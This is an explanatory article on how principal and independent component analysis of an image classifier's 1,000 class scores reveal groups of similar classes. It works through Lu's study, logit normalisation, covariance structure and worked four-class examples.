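# Finding groups of object classes in an image classifier's outputs with PCA and ICA

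## What a classifier's outputs contain besides the answer

An image classifier gives a picture a score for every class on a fixed list, such as Siberian husky, school bus and strawberry. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer, and most users discard the other scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are statistical methods that find a modest number of patterns in a large table of numbers. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) applied both to the complete scores that a classifier gave to more than a million photographs. Classes that look alike appeared near each other in the results, dogs near dogs and vehicles near vehicles, although the training labels contained no information about which classes are alike.

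### The network and its labels

Lu's classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and the same weights are used at every position, so the layer can detect a diagonal edge anywhere in the picture. AlexNet, the network introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), has five convolutional layers and about 60 million weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the labels of the training pictures.

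The labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted by subject. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes ILSVRC2012, the set drawn from ImageNet for the 2012 round of a yearly competition. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 photographs per class. The organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no class is an ancestor of another. The list therefore has 120 breeds of dog but no class "dog". Some classes are hard to tell apart. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog, which are separate classes that most people would take for one.

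Each photograph has exactly one label, which is converted for training into a one-hot label, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. This conversion discards the WordNet hierarchy. Any two different one-hot labels are the same distance apart (the square root of 2), so the husky's label is as far from the Eskimo dog's as from the school bus's. One-hot labels cannot express that mistaking a dog for a teapot is a different sort of error from mistaking it for a cat, a distinction that *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (Adelöw, Gamba and Maki, 2025) points out.

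### From a picture to a thousand probabilities

Lu's published results come from GoogLeNet, the network of Szegedy and colleagues. A picture enters it as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. After the last convolutional block, what remains is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 1,024 numbers at each. The network averages over the 49 positions and obtains a single list of 1,024 numbers, the penultimate features, written h. (In AlexNet this list has 4,096 entries.)

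The last layer with weights turns the features into scores:

y = Wh + b

Here W is a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,024 columns, b is a list of 1,000 constants called biases, and y holds the logits, which are the raw scores for each class. For a single class i, yᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the i-th row of W. The logits for husky and school bus, like all the others, are weighted sums of the same 1,024 features, plus a bias. If two classes have similar rows in W, their logits rise and fall together from one picture to the next.

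Logits can be negative and can have any size. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that are all positive and sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is usually 1. Since the exponential of a number is never zero, every class gets some probability, even a clearly wrong one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels in the fraction.

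### Dark knowledge

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that nearly all of the 999 other probabilities are tiny, but that some are far larger than others and the order makes sense. In their example, a good network will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to make that mistake than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. They called this dark knowledge in the slides of a talk, *Dark knowledge*, though the phrase does not occur in the paper. It has since become a standard term. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, define it as the similarity structure in the probabilities of the wrong classes, while *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) places it in the logits. For a single picture, the logits and the probabilities put the classes in the same order, because softmax preserves it, but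 the sizes of the gaps between classes differ greatly.

In a toy example from the talk, which Lu reuses, a classifier with four classes (cow, dog, cat and car) receives a picture of a dog. It returns probabilities of one in a million for cow, 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat and one in a billion for car. Cow is a thousand times as probable as car, but both would look like zero on a chart. Raising the temperature makes the difference visible. A temperature of 3 divides all logits by 3, which is equivalent to taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. The cube roots are 0.01, 0.965, 0.464 and 0.001, and dividing each by their sum, 1.441, gives the fourth row of the table.

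| | cow | dog | cat | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities at T = 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Their natural logarithms | −13.8 | −0.1 | −2.3 | −20.7 |
| Probabilities at T = 3, recomputed | 0.007 | 0.670 | 0.322 | 0.0007 |
| Probabilities at T = 3, as Lu prints them | 0.015 | 0.664 | 0.319 | 0.001 |

Lu's printed value for cow, 0.015, is about twice the correct one. The printed row closely fits a starting probability of 10⁻⁵, so the error probably comes from one wrong exponent. Nothing else in the study depends on it.

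A higher temperature adds no information, since anyone who has the ordinary probabilities to enough decimal places can compute the softened ones. It only changes which differences are large enough to affect an analysis. In the row of logarithms, which at T = 1 are the logits up to a shared constant, the gap between cow and car (6.9) is about three times the gap between dog and cat (2.2). A statistical method will therefore give much weight to differences among unlikely classes if it works on logits, and almost none if it works on probabilities. Lu tried both the softmax probabilities and a rescaled version of the logits as input.

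### Is the order real?

The four-class example is invented, so it cannot show that real networks behave this way. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports outputs from a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes with one-hot labels. For a photograph of an Afghan hound, the network gave 0.43 to Afghan hound, 0.30 to German shepherd, 0.07 to llama, and 0.03 each to golden retriever and poodle. Strawberry, pomegranate and dragonfly were among the five lowest-scoring classes. A llama is not a dog, but like an Afghan hound it has long hair and a narrow face. The resemblance is less clear in the paper's other example, a picture of a bee, which got 0.30 for bee, 0.18 for Yorkshire terrier and 0.12 for guinea pig. The researchers chose both pictures to show where a rival method fails, so they may not be typical, but the bee result is a good reason not to read much into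 the ranking for one image.

Averaging outputs over many images reduces the effect of odd cases. Adelöw and colleagues averaged a network's outputs over all pictures of each class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, animals came out as similar to other animals, and bird as similar to airplane, though the pattern was fainter than with the training method they propose. Kang and Kim tested whether such averages are similar across networks. They took the mean probabilities that a large network gave to the wrong classes of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and compared them with how often a smaller, separately trained network predicted each wrong class. The correlation was about 0.85. A stricter measure of overlap, which compares the individual values, gave only 0.38, so the two networks share the broad pattern of resemblance but match much less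 closely on the exact values.

An experiment by Hinton and colleagues gives strong evidence that the small probabilities carry usable information. They used distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the softened outputs of a large one, to train a network on handwritten digits, but left out every picture of a 3. The small network could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to pictures of other digits. On the test set it got 133 of the 1,010 threes wrong. Most of these errors came from a bias for class 3 that was much too low, and raising it by 3.5 cut the errors to 14. The researchers chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set itself, so 14 somewhat understates the error. Even so, the small network recognised 98.6% of the threes after learning about them only from the large network's outputs for other digits.

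It is less certain whether the lowest scores also carry information. Hinton and colleagues note that training hardly constrains logits far below the average, so these could be mostly noise, though they might also be useful. When their small network had only 30 units in each of its two hidden layers, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which they took to suggest that ignoring the lowest logits can help. The same uncertainty applies to any analysis that uses all 1,000 scores.

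### Where the labels are silent

The order needs explaining, because the training target doesn't specify it. With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss that training lowers is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose that two networks both give 0.9 to dog for the picture of the dog, but one puts nearly all of the remaining 0.1 on cat and the other puts it on car. Both have a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.105, so the loss doesn't favour either network. Yet trained networks tend to give cat a higher probability than car. The explanation has to involve the pictures and the fact that the network computes all class scores from one shared set of features.

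Hinton and colleagues had already used the effect to group classes. For JFT, an internal Google dataset with 100 million images and 15,000 labels, they computed how the predicted probabilities of each pair of classes vary together, then ran a standard clustering algorithm on the resulting table. One cluster held several kinds of bridge along with viaduct and chimney, and another held a Toyota Corolla, two Opels and a Mazda. The procedure did not require the images' correct labels. They used the clusters to decide which easily confused classes to assign to each specialist network.

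Lu studied the structure itself, using GoogLeNet and AlexNet, both trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two networks gave similar results, so the paper shows only GoogLeNet's. Lu passed all the training images of ILSVRC2012 through the network, recorded the 1,000 outputs for each, and applied PCA, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most, and ICA, which looks for directions whose values are as independent as possible. Either method yields a set of components, each of which assigns one weight to every class. Lu claims that the components can be read as visual features that similar classes share, with some that stand for "dog-ness" or "car-ness". The paper, which appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2016, also uses the components to recognise classes for which the network had no training pictures. The network had been trained on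 the same images Lu analysed, and for such images, Lu remarks, softmax leaves one or a few high values and pushes nearly all the others towards zero.

The data form a table with 1,281,167 rows, one for each photograph, and 1,000 columns, one for each class. This table can be plotted in two ways. One plot shows each photograph as a point, positioned by its values on two components. Pictures of huskies would probably gather in one region, because the network is trained to give them all the same answer. The other plot shows each class as a point, positioned by its weights in those two components. Lu uses the second kind, so each of Lu's plots has exactly 1,000 points, regardless of how many photographs went into the calculation. The point marked "zebra" records how much the zebra score contributes to each component over photographs of every kind, and does not represent a picture of a zebra or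 an average of such pictures. Two classes are close together when their scores contribute to both components in similar proportion, although nothing in the training labels specifies which classes should be close.

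## From class scores to principal components

PCA and ICA work on a table of numbers and nothing else, so the form in which the class scores enter the table affects everything that comes out. The scores can enter as softmax probabilities, as raw logits, or as what Lu calls normalised logits. To get these, Lu subtracts a picture's smallest logit from all its logits and divides the results by their sum:

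xᵢ = (yᵢ − min y) / Σⱼ (yⱼ − min y)

### One picture, several sets of numbers

Suppose a four-class network takes a picture of a dog as input and outputs logits of 8 for dog, 6 for cat, 1 for car and 0 for bus.

| | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Logits minus their mean (3.75) | 4.25 | 2.25 | −2.75 | −3.75 |
| Softmax at T = 1 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
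| Normalised logits | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 |

The logit for dog is 2 higher than the logit for cat, and the logit for car is 1 higher than the logit for bus. Normalising the logits keeps the first gap about twice the second, at 0.13 and 0.07, whereas softmax gives gaps of 0.76 and 0.0005.

Normalised logits are never negative and sum to one, so Lu still calls them a probability distribution, but they don't estimate how likely each class is. Over 1,000 classes, they always average 0.001. If an image's raw logits had a mean of 0, a minimum of −5 and a maximum of 20, the top class would get only 0.005 after normalisation, whereas softmax could give it nearly 1.

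The rescaling also loses information. Logits of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 produce the same normalised logits as 8, 6, 1 and 0, although softmax gives dog a probability of 0.36 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A clear picture and a very doubtful one can therefore contribute identical rows to the table. Another weakness is that the smallest logit enters the formula for every class. If the bus logit fell from 0 to −5, the normalised score for dog would drop from 0.53 to 0.43 and the score for car would rise from 0.07 to 0.20, even though their own logits had not changed. If very low logits are mostly noise, as Hinton and colleagues suspected, then noise in the lowest one affects the other scores in the row.

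Experiments still favour logits of some kind over probabilities. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, using Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene. They ran an AlexNet on 36,500 of the pictures and computed the correlation between the scores for each pair of classes. With probabilities, the correlations were heavily skewed. A small minority of pairs had much higher correlations than the rest, so only small, tight groups could show up. Logits gave a less skewed distribution, and a standard clustering algorithm then sorted the classes into two large blocks, rooms and outdoor scenes. The curators of Places365 had also divided the classes into indoor and outdoor, but the algorithm was not given this division. Replacing the probabilities with their ranks also made the correlations less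 skewed, but Alsallakh and colleagues found that ranks give coarser groups.

One of Lu's results is consistent with this. In experiments on recognising classes without training pictures, Lu tried softmax at several temperatures as well as normalised logits. Components computed on normalised logits gave the best accuracy, even though Lu then used ordinary softmax probabilities as the scores for each new picture.

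### The part that all classes share

Raw logits also have a drawback, because PCA can pick up variation in them that has no bearing on the network's answers. Adding the same amount to all of a picture's logits leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, and *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that no other addition does. Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that one can therefore add the same list of numbers to every row of the last layer's W without changing any probability. This shifts all of a picture's logits by the same amount, but the amount differs from picture to picture. PCA on raw logits could return this shift as its first component, with the same loading on every class.

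Subtracting each picture's mean logit, as in the second row of the table, removes the shared movement and keeps every difference between classes. The same correction works on the weights. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which presents a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs, subtracts from each weight the average of the weights connecting the same feature to all the classes. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a feature that raises every class's logit equally no longer appears to matter.

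Normalised logits need no such correction. If m is a picture's mean logit and n the number of classes, a little algebra turns Lu's formula into

xᵢ = 1/n + (yᵢ − m) / (n(m − min y))

For dog in the example, this is 0.25 + 4.25/15, or 0.53. So Lu's version amounts to subtracting the mean logit and then dividing by n times the difference between the mean and lowest logits, which varies from picture to picture.

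How much the shared movement matters for raw logits depends on how the network was trained. A picture's mean logit is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant from the biases, and the weights are the column sums of W divided by n. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) showed that the training loss does not push these column sums up or down, so in the limit of very small training steps they keep their random starting values throughout training. Many training recipes include weight decay, which moves every weight slightly towards zero at each step and makes the column sums shrink exponentially. In the paper's tests on VGG-16, a convolutional network, with a reduced version of ImageNet, the measured sums closely followed the predicted curves.

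Their formula lets us estimate the effect in a typical network. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNets, a family of very deep classifiers, and trained them with a weight decay of 0.0001, a momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. At those settings, the column sums should shrink to about a third of their size every 10,000 steps. Training ran for up to 600,000 steps, with lower learning rates later on, so little of the shared movement should remain. In a network trained without weight decay, it would remain as an accidental mixture of features fixed by the random starting weights.

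### From the table to the components

PCA first centres the columns of the table by subtracting each class's average score over all pictures from that class's scores. Subtracting a picture's mean logit is a different operation, since it works along a row.

PCA next computes the covariance of each pair of classes. For classes i and j, it multiplies the two centred scores of each picture and averages the products over all the pictures. The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be high in the same pictures, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The covariances form a symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix C, whose diagonal holds the variance of each class. The remaining steps of PCA use only C.

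A component is a list e of 1,000 loadings, one per class, whose squares sum to one. It assigns a value to every picture: multiply each centred score by the loading of its class and add up the products. The variance of these values over all pictures equals eᵀCe. The first principal component is the list that makes this variance as large as possible. The second does the same among all lists perpendicular to the first (two lists are perpendicular if the products of their loadings sum to zero), and so on down to the thousandth. The lists that satisfy these conditions are eigenvectors of C, which means that

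Ce = λe

Multiplying e by C only rescales e by a factor λ, the eigenvalue, which equals the variance along that component. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the classes, so each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by that total.

Lu stacks the eigenvectors as the rows of a matrix Eᵀ, so a class's coordinates in a plot are its entries in two of these rows. The squared loadings in each row sum to one, so loadings are small. A component that weighted all 1,000 classes equally would give each class a loading of 0.032, and one that weighted only the 120 dog breeds, all equally, would give each breed 0.091.

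Components are more flexible than clusters because a class can have a sizeable loading on several components. Alsallakh and colleagues found clustering too restrictive for a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Their algorithm first separated men from women, which scattered the people who usually wear glasses over many subgroups and split the actors who appear mainly in black-and-white photographs into a male and a female group. They recovered the glasses wearers only with a method that allows groups to overlap. That group reflected a visible feature of the pictures, since the scores fell significantly when the network was shown the same celebrities without glasses.

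### How the last layer limits the components

For raw logits, the covariance matrix follows from the last layer. Since y = Wh + b, the average logits are Wh̄ + b, where h̄ is the average feature vector. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias:

y − ȳ = W(h − h̄)

The covariance matrix is the average of (y − ȳ)(y − ȳ)ᵀ over all pictures. W is the same for every picture, so it can move outside the average:

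Cov(y) = W Cov(h) Wᵀ

The covariance between the scores of classes i and j is wᵢᵀ Cov(h) wⱼ, where wᵢ and wⱼ are rows of W. Similar rows therefore produce a high covariance only along features that vary across the pictures. The components thus depend on both the network and the pictures. The same GoogLeNet would yield different components if the table contained only indoor photographs.

The formula also limits how many components can have nonzero variance. W(h − h̄) is a weighted sum of the columns of W, one column per feature. If a network has d features, the centred logits of all pictures therefore lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, however many classes there are, and any component perpendicular to that subspace has zero variance. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives the same bound for a matrix closely related to the covariance matrix but computed without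 centring, and adds that the number can be lower if the features do not span all d dimensions.

The GoogLeNet of Szegedy and colleagues has more features than classes, so its last layer doesn't further limit how many principal components of the logits can have nonzero variance. In ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet of He and colleagues, 512 features feed 1,000 classes, so at least 488 of the 1,000 principal components must have zero variance. The loadings of those components don't describe how the logits vary. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

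The bound on raw logits does not apply to softmax outputs, because the exponential is nonlinear. But softmax probabilities sum to one, which removes one dimension. Hoyt and Owen (2021) had to allow for this in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, where the outputs of a ten-class network span at most nine dimensions. Normalised logits also sum to one, so at most 999 components have any variance for GoogLeNet. For ResNet-18 the limit is 513, one more than for raw logits, because dividing each picture's logits by a different number stops the biases from cancelling.

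### Four classes worked through

An example with four classes is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the logits for dog, cat, car and bus each have a variance of 1 over some large set of pictures. The two animals have a covariance of 0.6, as do the two vehicles, and each animal has a covariance of −0.05 with each vehicle:

| | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
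| cat | 0.6 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| car | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.6 |
| bus | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 1 |

To test whether a list of loadings is an eigenvector, multiply it by the matrix. For the list (1, 1, −1, −1), the dog row gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.7, the cat row also gives 1.7, and the car and bus rows give −1.7. The result is the original list times 1.7, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.7. The other three work in the same way. After rescaling, so that the squares in each row sum to one, the components are:

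| Eigenvalue | dog | cat | car | bus | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | animals against vehicles |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all together |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | dog against cat |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | car against bus |

The matrix contains two groups, and the first two components account for 80% of the variance, but neither component represents a single group. A component for animals alone would be (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). Its variance is 1.6, less than the 1.7 of the contrast between animals and vehicles, so PCA selects the contrast first. The groups are still visible in a plot of the first two components, where dog and cat share the point (0.5, 0.5) and car and bus share (−0.5, 0.5). The components span the right plane, but each group lies on a diagonal between the axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would align them with the groups,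 and ICA is one way to choose such a rotation.

The overall sign of each component is arbitrary, because if e is an eigenvector then so is −e, with the same eigenvalue, and a program may return either. The animal classes may therefore have positive loadings on the first component in one run and negative loadings in another.

Equal eigenvalues create a worse ambiguity. The lists (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) are also perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.4, so a program could correctly return them instead of the two sensible-looking components with that eigenvalue. Someone who interpreted the first list literally would then conclude that the network contrasts dogs and cars with cats and buses. When eigenvalues tie, PCA determines only the plane (or larger space) that the tied components span, and any set of perpendicular axes within it is equally valid.

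Components with nearly equal eigenvalues are unstable for the same reason. If the covariance between animals and vehicles were +0.05, "all together" would have the eigenvalue 1.7 and "animals against vehicles" 1.5, so their order would reverse. If the covariance were exactly zero, both eigenvalues would be 1.6, and the single groups would be valid components, but so would any other perpendicular axes in the same plane. A small error in estimating one covariance can therefore change which component comes first, or its direction.

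PCA can separate groups better than it does in this example, where the two groups have the same size and strength. A group of k classes with these variances and covariances has a variance of 1 + 0.6(k − 1) along the direction that weights its members equally, which is 72.4 for 120 dog breeds and 6.4 for ten other classes. If every breed had a covariance of −0.05 with each of the ten, the first component would give each breed a weight of about 0.09 and each other class only about −0.008, so it would be almost purely a dog component. Large groups come first when components are ordered by eigenvalue and can be nearly unmixed. PCA easily blends groups with similar variances. The order depends on how many classes take part and how strongly their scores vary, not on how meaningful a component is.

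Removing each picture's mean logit would reduce the eigenvalue of "all together" from 1.5 to zero and leave the other three components unchanged. With only two groups, raising both animal logits would then have the same effect as lowering both vehicle logits, so "more like an animal" would look the same as "less like a vehicle". With many groups the loss is minor, because removing the mean takes away only one dimension regardless of the number of classes.

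### What Lu's plots show

Lu plotted the 1,000 ImageNet classes on pairs of principal components, once for softmax outputs and once for normalised logits. With softmax outputs, most classes were near the origin, with loadings close to zero on both components. Visually similar classes further out lay along lines that were not aligned with the axes.

Blended groups produce lines of this kind. Suppose two components both contain a "dog" pattern, which is half as strong in the second as in the first. A breed that contributes strongly to the pattern has larger loadings than one that contributes weakly, but every breed's loading on the second component is half its loading on the first. All the breeds therefore fall on one line through the origin. A second group, blended in a different ratio, falls on another line.

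Bar charts in the same paper fit this reading. Lu reduced the softmax outputs to 20 components and plotted the loadings of three terriers (Border, Kerry blue and Irish) and three vehicles (trolleybus, minibus and sports car). With PCA, each class loaded on many components, so no single component represented terriers or vehicles.

Softmax itself may be responsible for much of the blending. Take the extreme case of a network that gives 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others, on a set with equally many pictures of each of the 1,000 classes. Every class then has a variance of about 0.001, every pair has a covariance of −0.000001, and 999 of the 1,000 eigenvalues are tied at 0.001. The covariance matrix contains no groups, and PCA could return almost any axes. (Logits can develop ties of this sort too, through the process called neural collapse, which makes the classes equally far apart late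 in training.)

Moderate confusion between similar classes does little to change this. Suppose that for pictures of two terriers the network splits the probability 0.7 to 0.3 in favour of the correct breed. The variance along "both terriers together" is still about 0.001, no higher than for a class the network never confuses with another, while the variance along "one terrier against the other" drops to 0.00016. The confusion lowers one eigenvalue and raises none, so it does not move the terriers towards the leading components. Those components then come from many nearly equal eigenvalues, and details such as the unequal number of pictures per class can determine which classes they mix. GoogLeNet's real outputs are less extreme than this, and Lu does not report the eigenvalues, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Anyone repeating the analysis could test it by printing the eigenvalues.

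The classes were more scattered over the plot with normalised logits, as expected, because every class's score now varies over pictures of every kind, including those on which its probability is practically zero. A wider scatter makes a plot easier to read, but it doesn't by itself make the groups more accurate. Lu's evidence for the groups in these plots is visual. Each plot shows a selected pair of components and labels only selected classes, and the paper has no numerical measure of how well similar classes group together.

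### Components for a few classes at a time

Hoyt and Owen object that computing principal components on many classes at once can obscure the patterns among a few classes that a network often confuses. They studied two networks with ten classes each, one of them a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Each point in their plots is a picture, whereas each point in Lu's is a class. Pictures of planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily on the first two components for all ten classes. When they ran PCA on those four classes alone, the pictures formed four long, separate clouds in the later layers, spreading out from a common origin.

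The four-class example shows why this happens. In the full analysis, "dog against cat" accounts for 10% of the variance and has the same eigenvalue as "car against bus", so PCA might not return it as a separate component. An analysis of dog and cat alone has only two components, "both together" with an eigenvalue of 1.6 and "dog against cat" with 0.4. "Dog against cat" now accounts for 20% of the variance, and no other component has the same eigenvalue. Among 1,000 classes, the contrast between two particular terriers could rank hundreds of places down.

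Running a new PCA for every subset of classes is laborious, so Hoyt and Owen propose computing one vector per class. They take only the pictures of that class, subtract the class's average, and keep the first principal component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so they choose the one that places the class's average further along the vector than the average of all pictures. A plot for cars and trucks then uses the car and truck vectors as its axes, and the same ten vectors work for every pair of classes. Unlike the components from a single PCA, these vectors need not be perpendicular.

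The method requires the correct label of every picture, so it loses part of what makes Lu's analysis interesting, which is that PCA on the whole table uses no labels. On ImageNet it would also produce 1,000 separate vectors, which would have to be compared in a further step to find groups. The objection to PCA applies most strongly to plots of the first two components. It applies less to an analysis that keeps 200, because a contrast between a few classes can still appear in a later component.

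Comparing class-specific vectors would also need care, because each vector describes how the pictures within a class differ from one another and gives little information about where the class lies relative to others. In the VGG network, the vectors for car and truck were roughly parallel in the first layers and almost perpendicular by layer 18, but the pictures of cars and trucks still overlapped considerably at that layer.

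## How ICA turns the axes towards single groups

In the four-class example, PCA found the right plane, but the animals and the vehicles lay on the plane's diagonals. The covariance matrix records only how pairs of scores vary together, so it gives no reason to prefer other axes. ICA also uses the shape of the distributions, such as how often a component's value is close to zero and how often it is very large.

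Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people who speak at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on the distances. If the voices are statistically independent, ICA can recover both from the recordings alone, without knowing the weights. The model is

x = As

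where x holds the recordings, s the voices and A, the mixing matrix, the weights. For a classifier, x holds the centred class scores of one picture, and s holds hidden quantities such as how dog-like or car-like the picture is. ICA estimates a demixing matrix B that recovers these quantities from the scores, s = Bx. (Lu writes W for this matrix, a letter already taken by the weights of the last layer.)

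The comparison with voices is imperfect because two people can talk at once, but an ImageNet photograph usually has one main subject. A picture with a high value for dogs therefore tends to have a low value for vehicles. If one component equalled 1 for pictures of the 120 dog breeds and 0 for all others, and another did the same for 120 other classes, the two would have a correlation of −0.14, given equally many pictures per class. ICA components must be uncorrelated, so ICA could only approximate these two.

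### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero, and independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. Hyvärinen and Oja show the difference with a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Both variables have mean zero and one of them is always zero, so their covariance is zero. But they are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

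Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the four points into (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). The first coordinate now gives no information about the second, so the two are independent. The covariance matrix is the same before and after the rotation, so PCA could not have found these axes.

Rotation cannot recover the original axes if the hidden quantities are Gaussian. Two uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud whose density depends only on the distance from the centre, so the data contain no information about the directions of the original axes. Hyvärinen and Oja note that ICA still works if only one hidden quantity is Gaussian, because the others fix its direction. If two are Gaussian, ICA cannot determine the axes within their plane.

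### Whitening, then a rotation

ICA usually proceeds in two stages, and the demixing matrix is their product:

B = VU

The matrix U whitens the data by computing the principal components and dividing each by its standard deviation, the square root of its eigenvalue, so that all have a variance of 1. Keeping only the components with the largest eigenvalues reduces the number of dimensions. The matrix V then rotates the whitened scores z = Ux. Every rotation leaves them uncorrelated with unit variance, so choosing V requires another criterion.

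The textbook *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) calls whitening half of ICA because it determines about half of the unknown parameters. A general matrix for 200 components has 40,000 free parameters, but the rotation that remains to be found after whitening has only 19,900. In two dimensions, that rotation is a single angle.

The criterion for V comes from the central limit theorem, according to which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. A mixture of two hidden quantities is therefore usually closer to Gaussian than either quantity alone, and the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for unmixed ones. A common measure is kurtosis:

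kurtosis = E[x⁴] / E[x²]² − 3

Here x has a mean of zero and E is the average over all pictures. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 0. A variable that is nearly always close to zero and occasionally very large has a high positive kurtosis, and a flat distribution has a negative kurtosis. If two independent quantities have unit variance and the same kurtosis κ, a direction at an angle θ to one of them has a kurtosis of κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This equals κ along either quantity and κ/2 halfway between them.

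ICA can use measures other than kurtosis. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* showed that almost any error function can supply one, including functions that a few extreme values hardly affect.

### The four classes again

Whitening divides the component "animals against vehicles" by √1.7 and "all together" by √1.5. If the hidden animal and vehicle values are independent and each has a kurtosis of 6, then each whitened component has a kurtosis of 3, because it lies at 45 degrees to both the animal and vehicle axes. Rotating the components 22.5 degrees towards the groups raises their kurtosis to 4.5, and rotating them the full 45 degrees raises it to the maximum of 6.

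| | dog | cat | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened "animals against vehicles" | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Whitened "all together" | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Demixing row for animals | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mixing column for animals | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The demixing row is the sum of the two rows above it, divided by √2. Their difference gives the row for vehicles, (0.02, 0.02, 0.56, 0.56), so each group now has its own axis.

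The table has two lists for the same component because computing a component from the class scores is a different task from rebuilding the scores. A demixing row contains the weights for adding up the class scores to get the component's value. A mixing column shows how much each class's score changes when that value rises by 1. In this example, both lists single out the animals, and only the tiny entries for the vehicles differ in sign between the lists.

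The mixing and demixing loadings can disagree much more. Suppose that the husky score equals a "dog" value d, and that the score for dogsled, another ImageNet class, equals d + t, where t is a "sled" value. Subtracting the husky score from the dogsled score recovers t, so husky has a demixing loading of −1 on the sled component. But its mixing loading is 0, because t doesn't affect the husky score. Someone who read the demixing row as a description of sleds would wrongly conclude that huskies are the opposite of sleds.

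Lu plots the rows of the demixing matrix, each rescaled to unit length. In these ICA plots, a class far from the origin has a large weight in computing a component, but its score may not respond strongly to that component. The PCA plots do not have this problem because, without whitening, the same loadings are used to compute the components and to rebuild the scores. For ICA, the columns of the mixing matrix A would show how strongly each class's score responds to a component. They can be computed without further training, because A = ED^½Vᵀ, where E holds the eigenvectors that PCA kept and D their eigenvalues.

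### Lu's algorithm

Lu starts V as a random orthogonal matrix (one whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1) and adjusts it a little at a time. For the whitened scores z of one picture, the printed update is

V ← V + μ g(Vz)zᵀ + ½(I − VVᵀ)Vᵀ, with g(s) = −tanh(s)

where μ is the learning rate and I the identity matrix. The middle term turns each row of V away from the picture's z, by an amount that depends on the tanh of the component's value s. For small values tanh(s) is close to s, but it never exceeds 1, so a picture with a value of 10 gets scarcely more weight through this factor than one with a value of 3. The rows cannot simply shrink, because V has to stay orthogonal. Over many pictures they settle on directions in which most values are near zero and a few are extreme.

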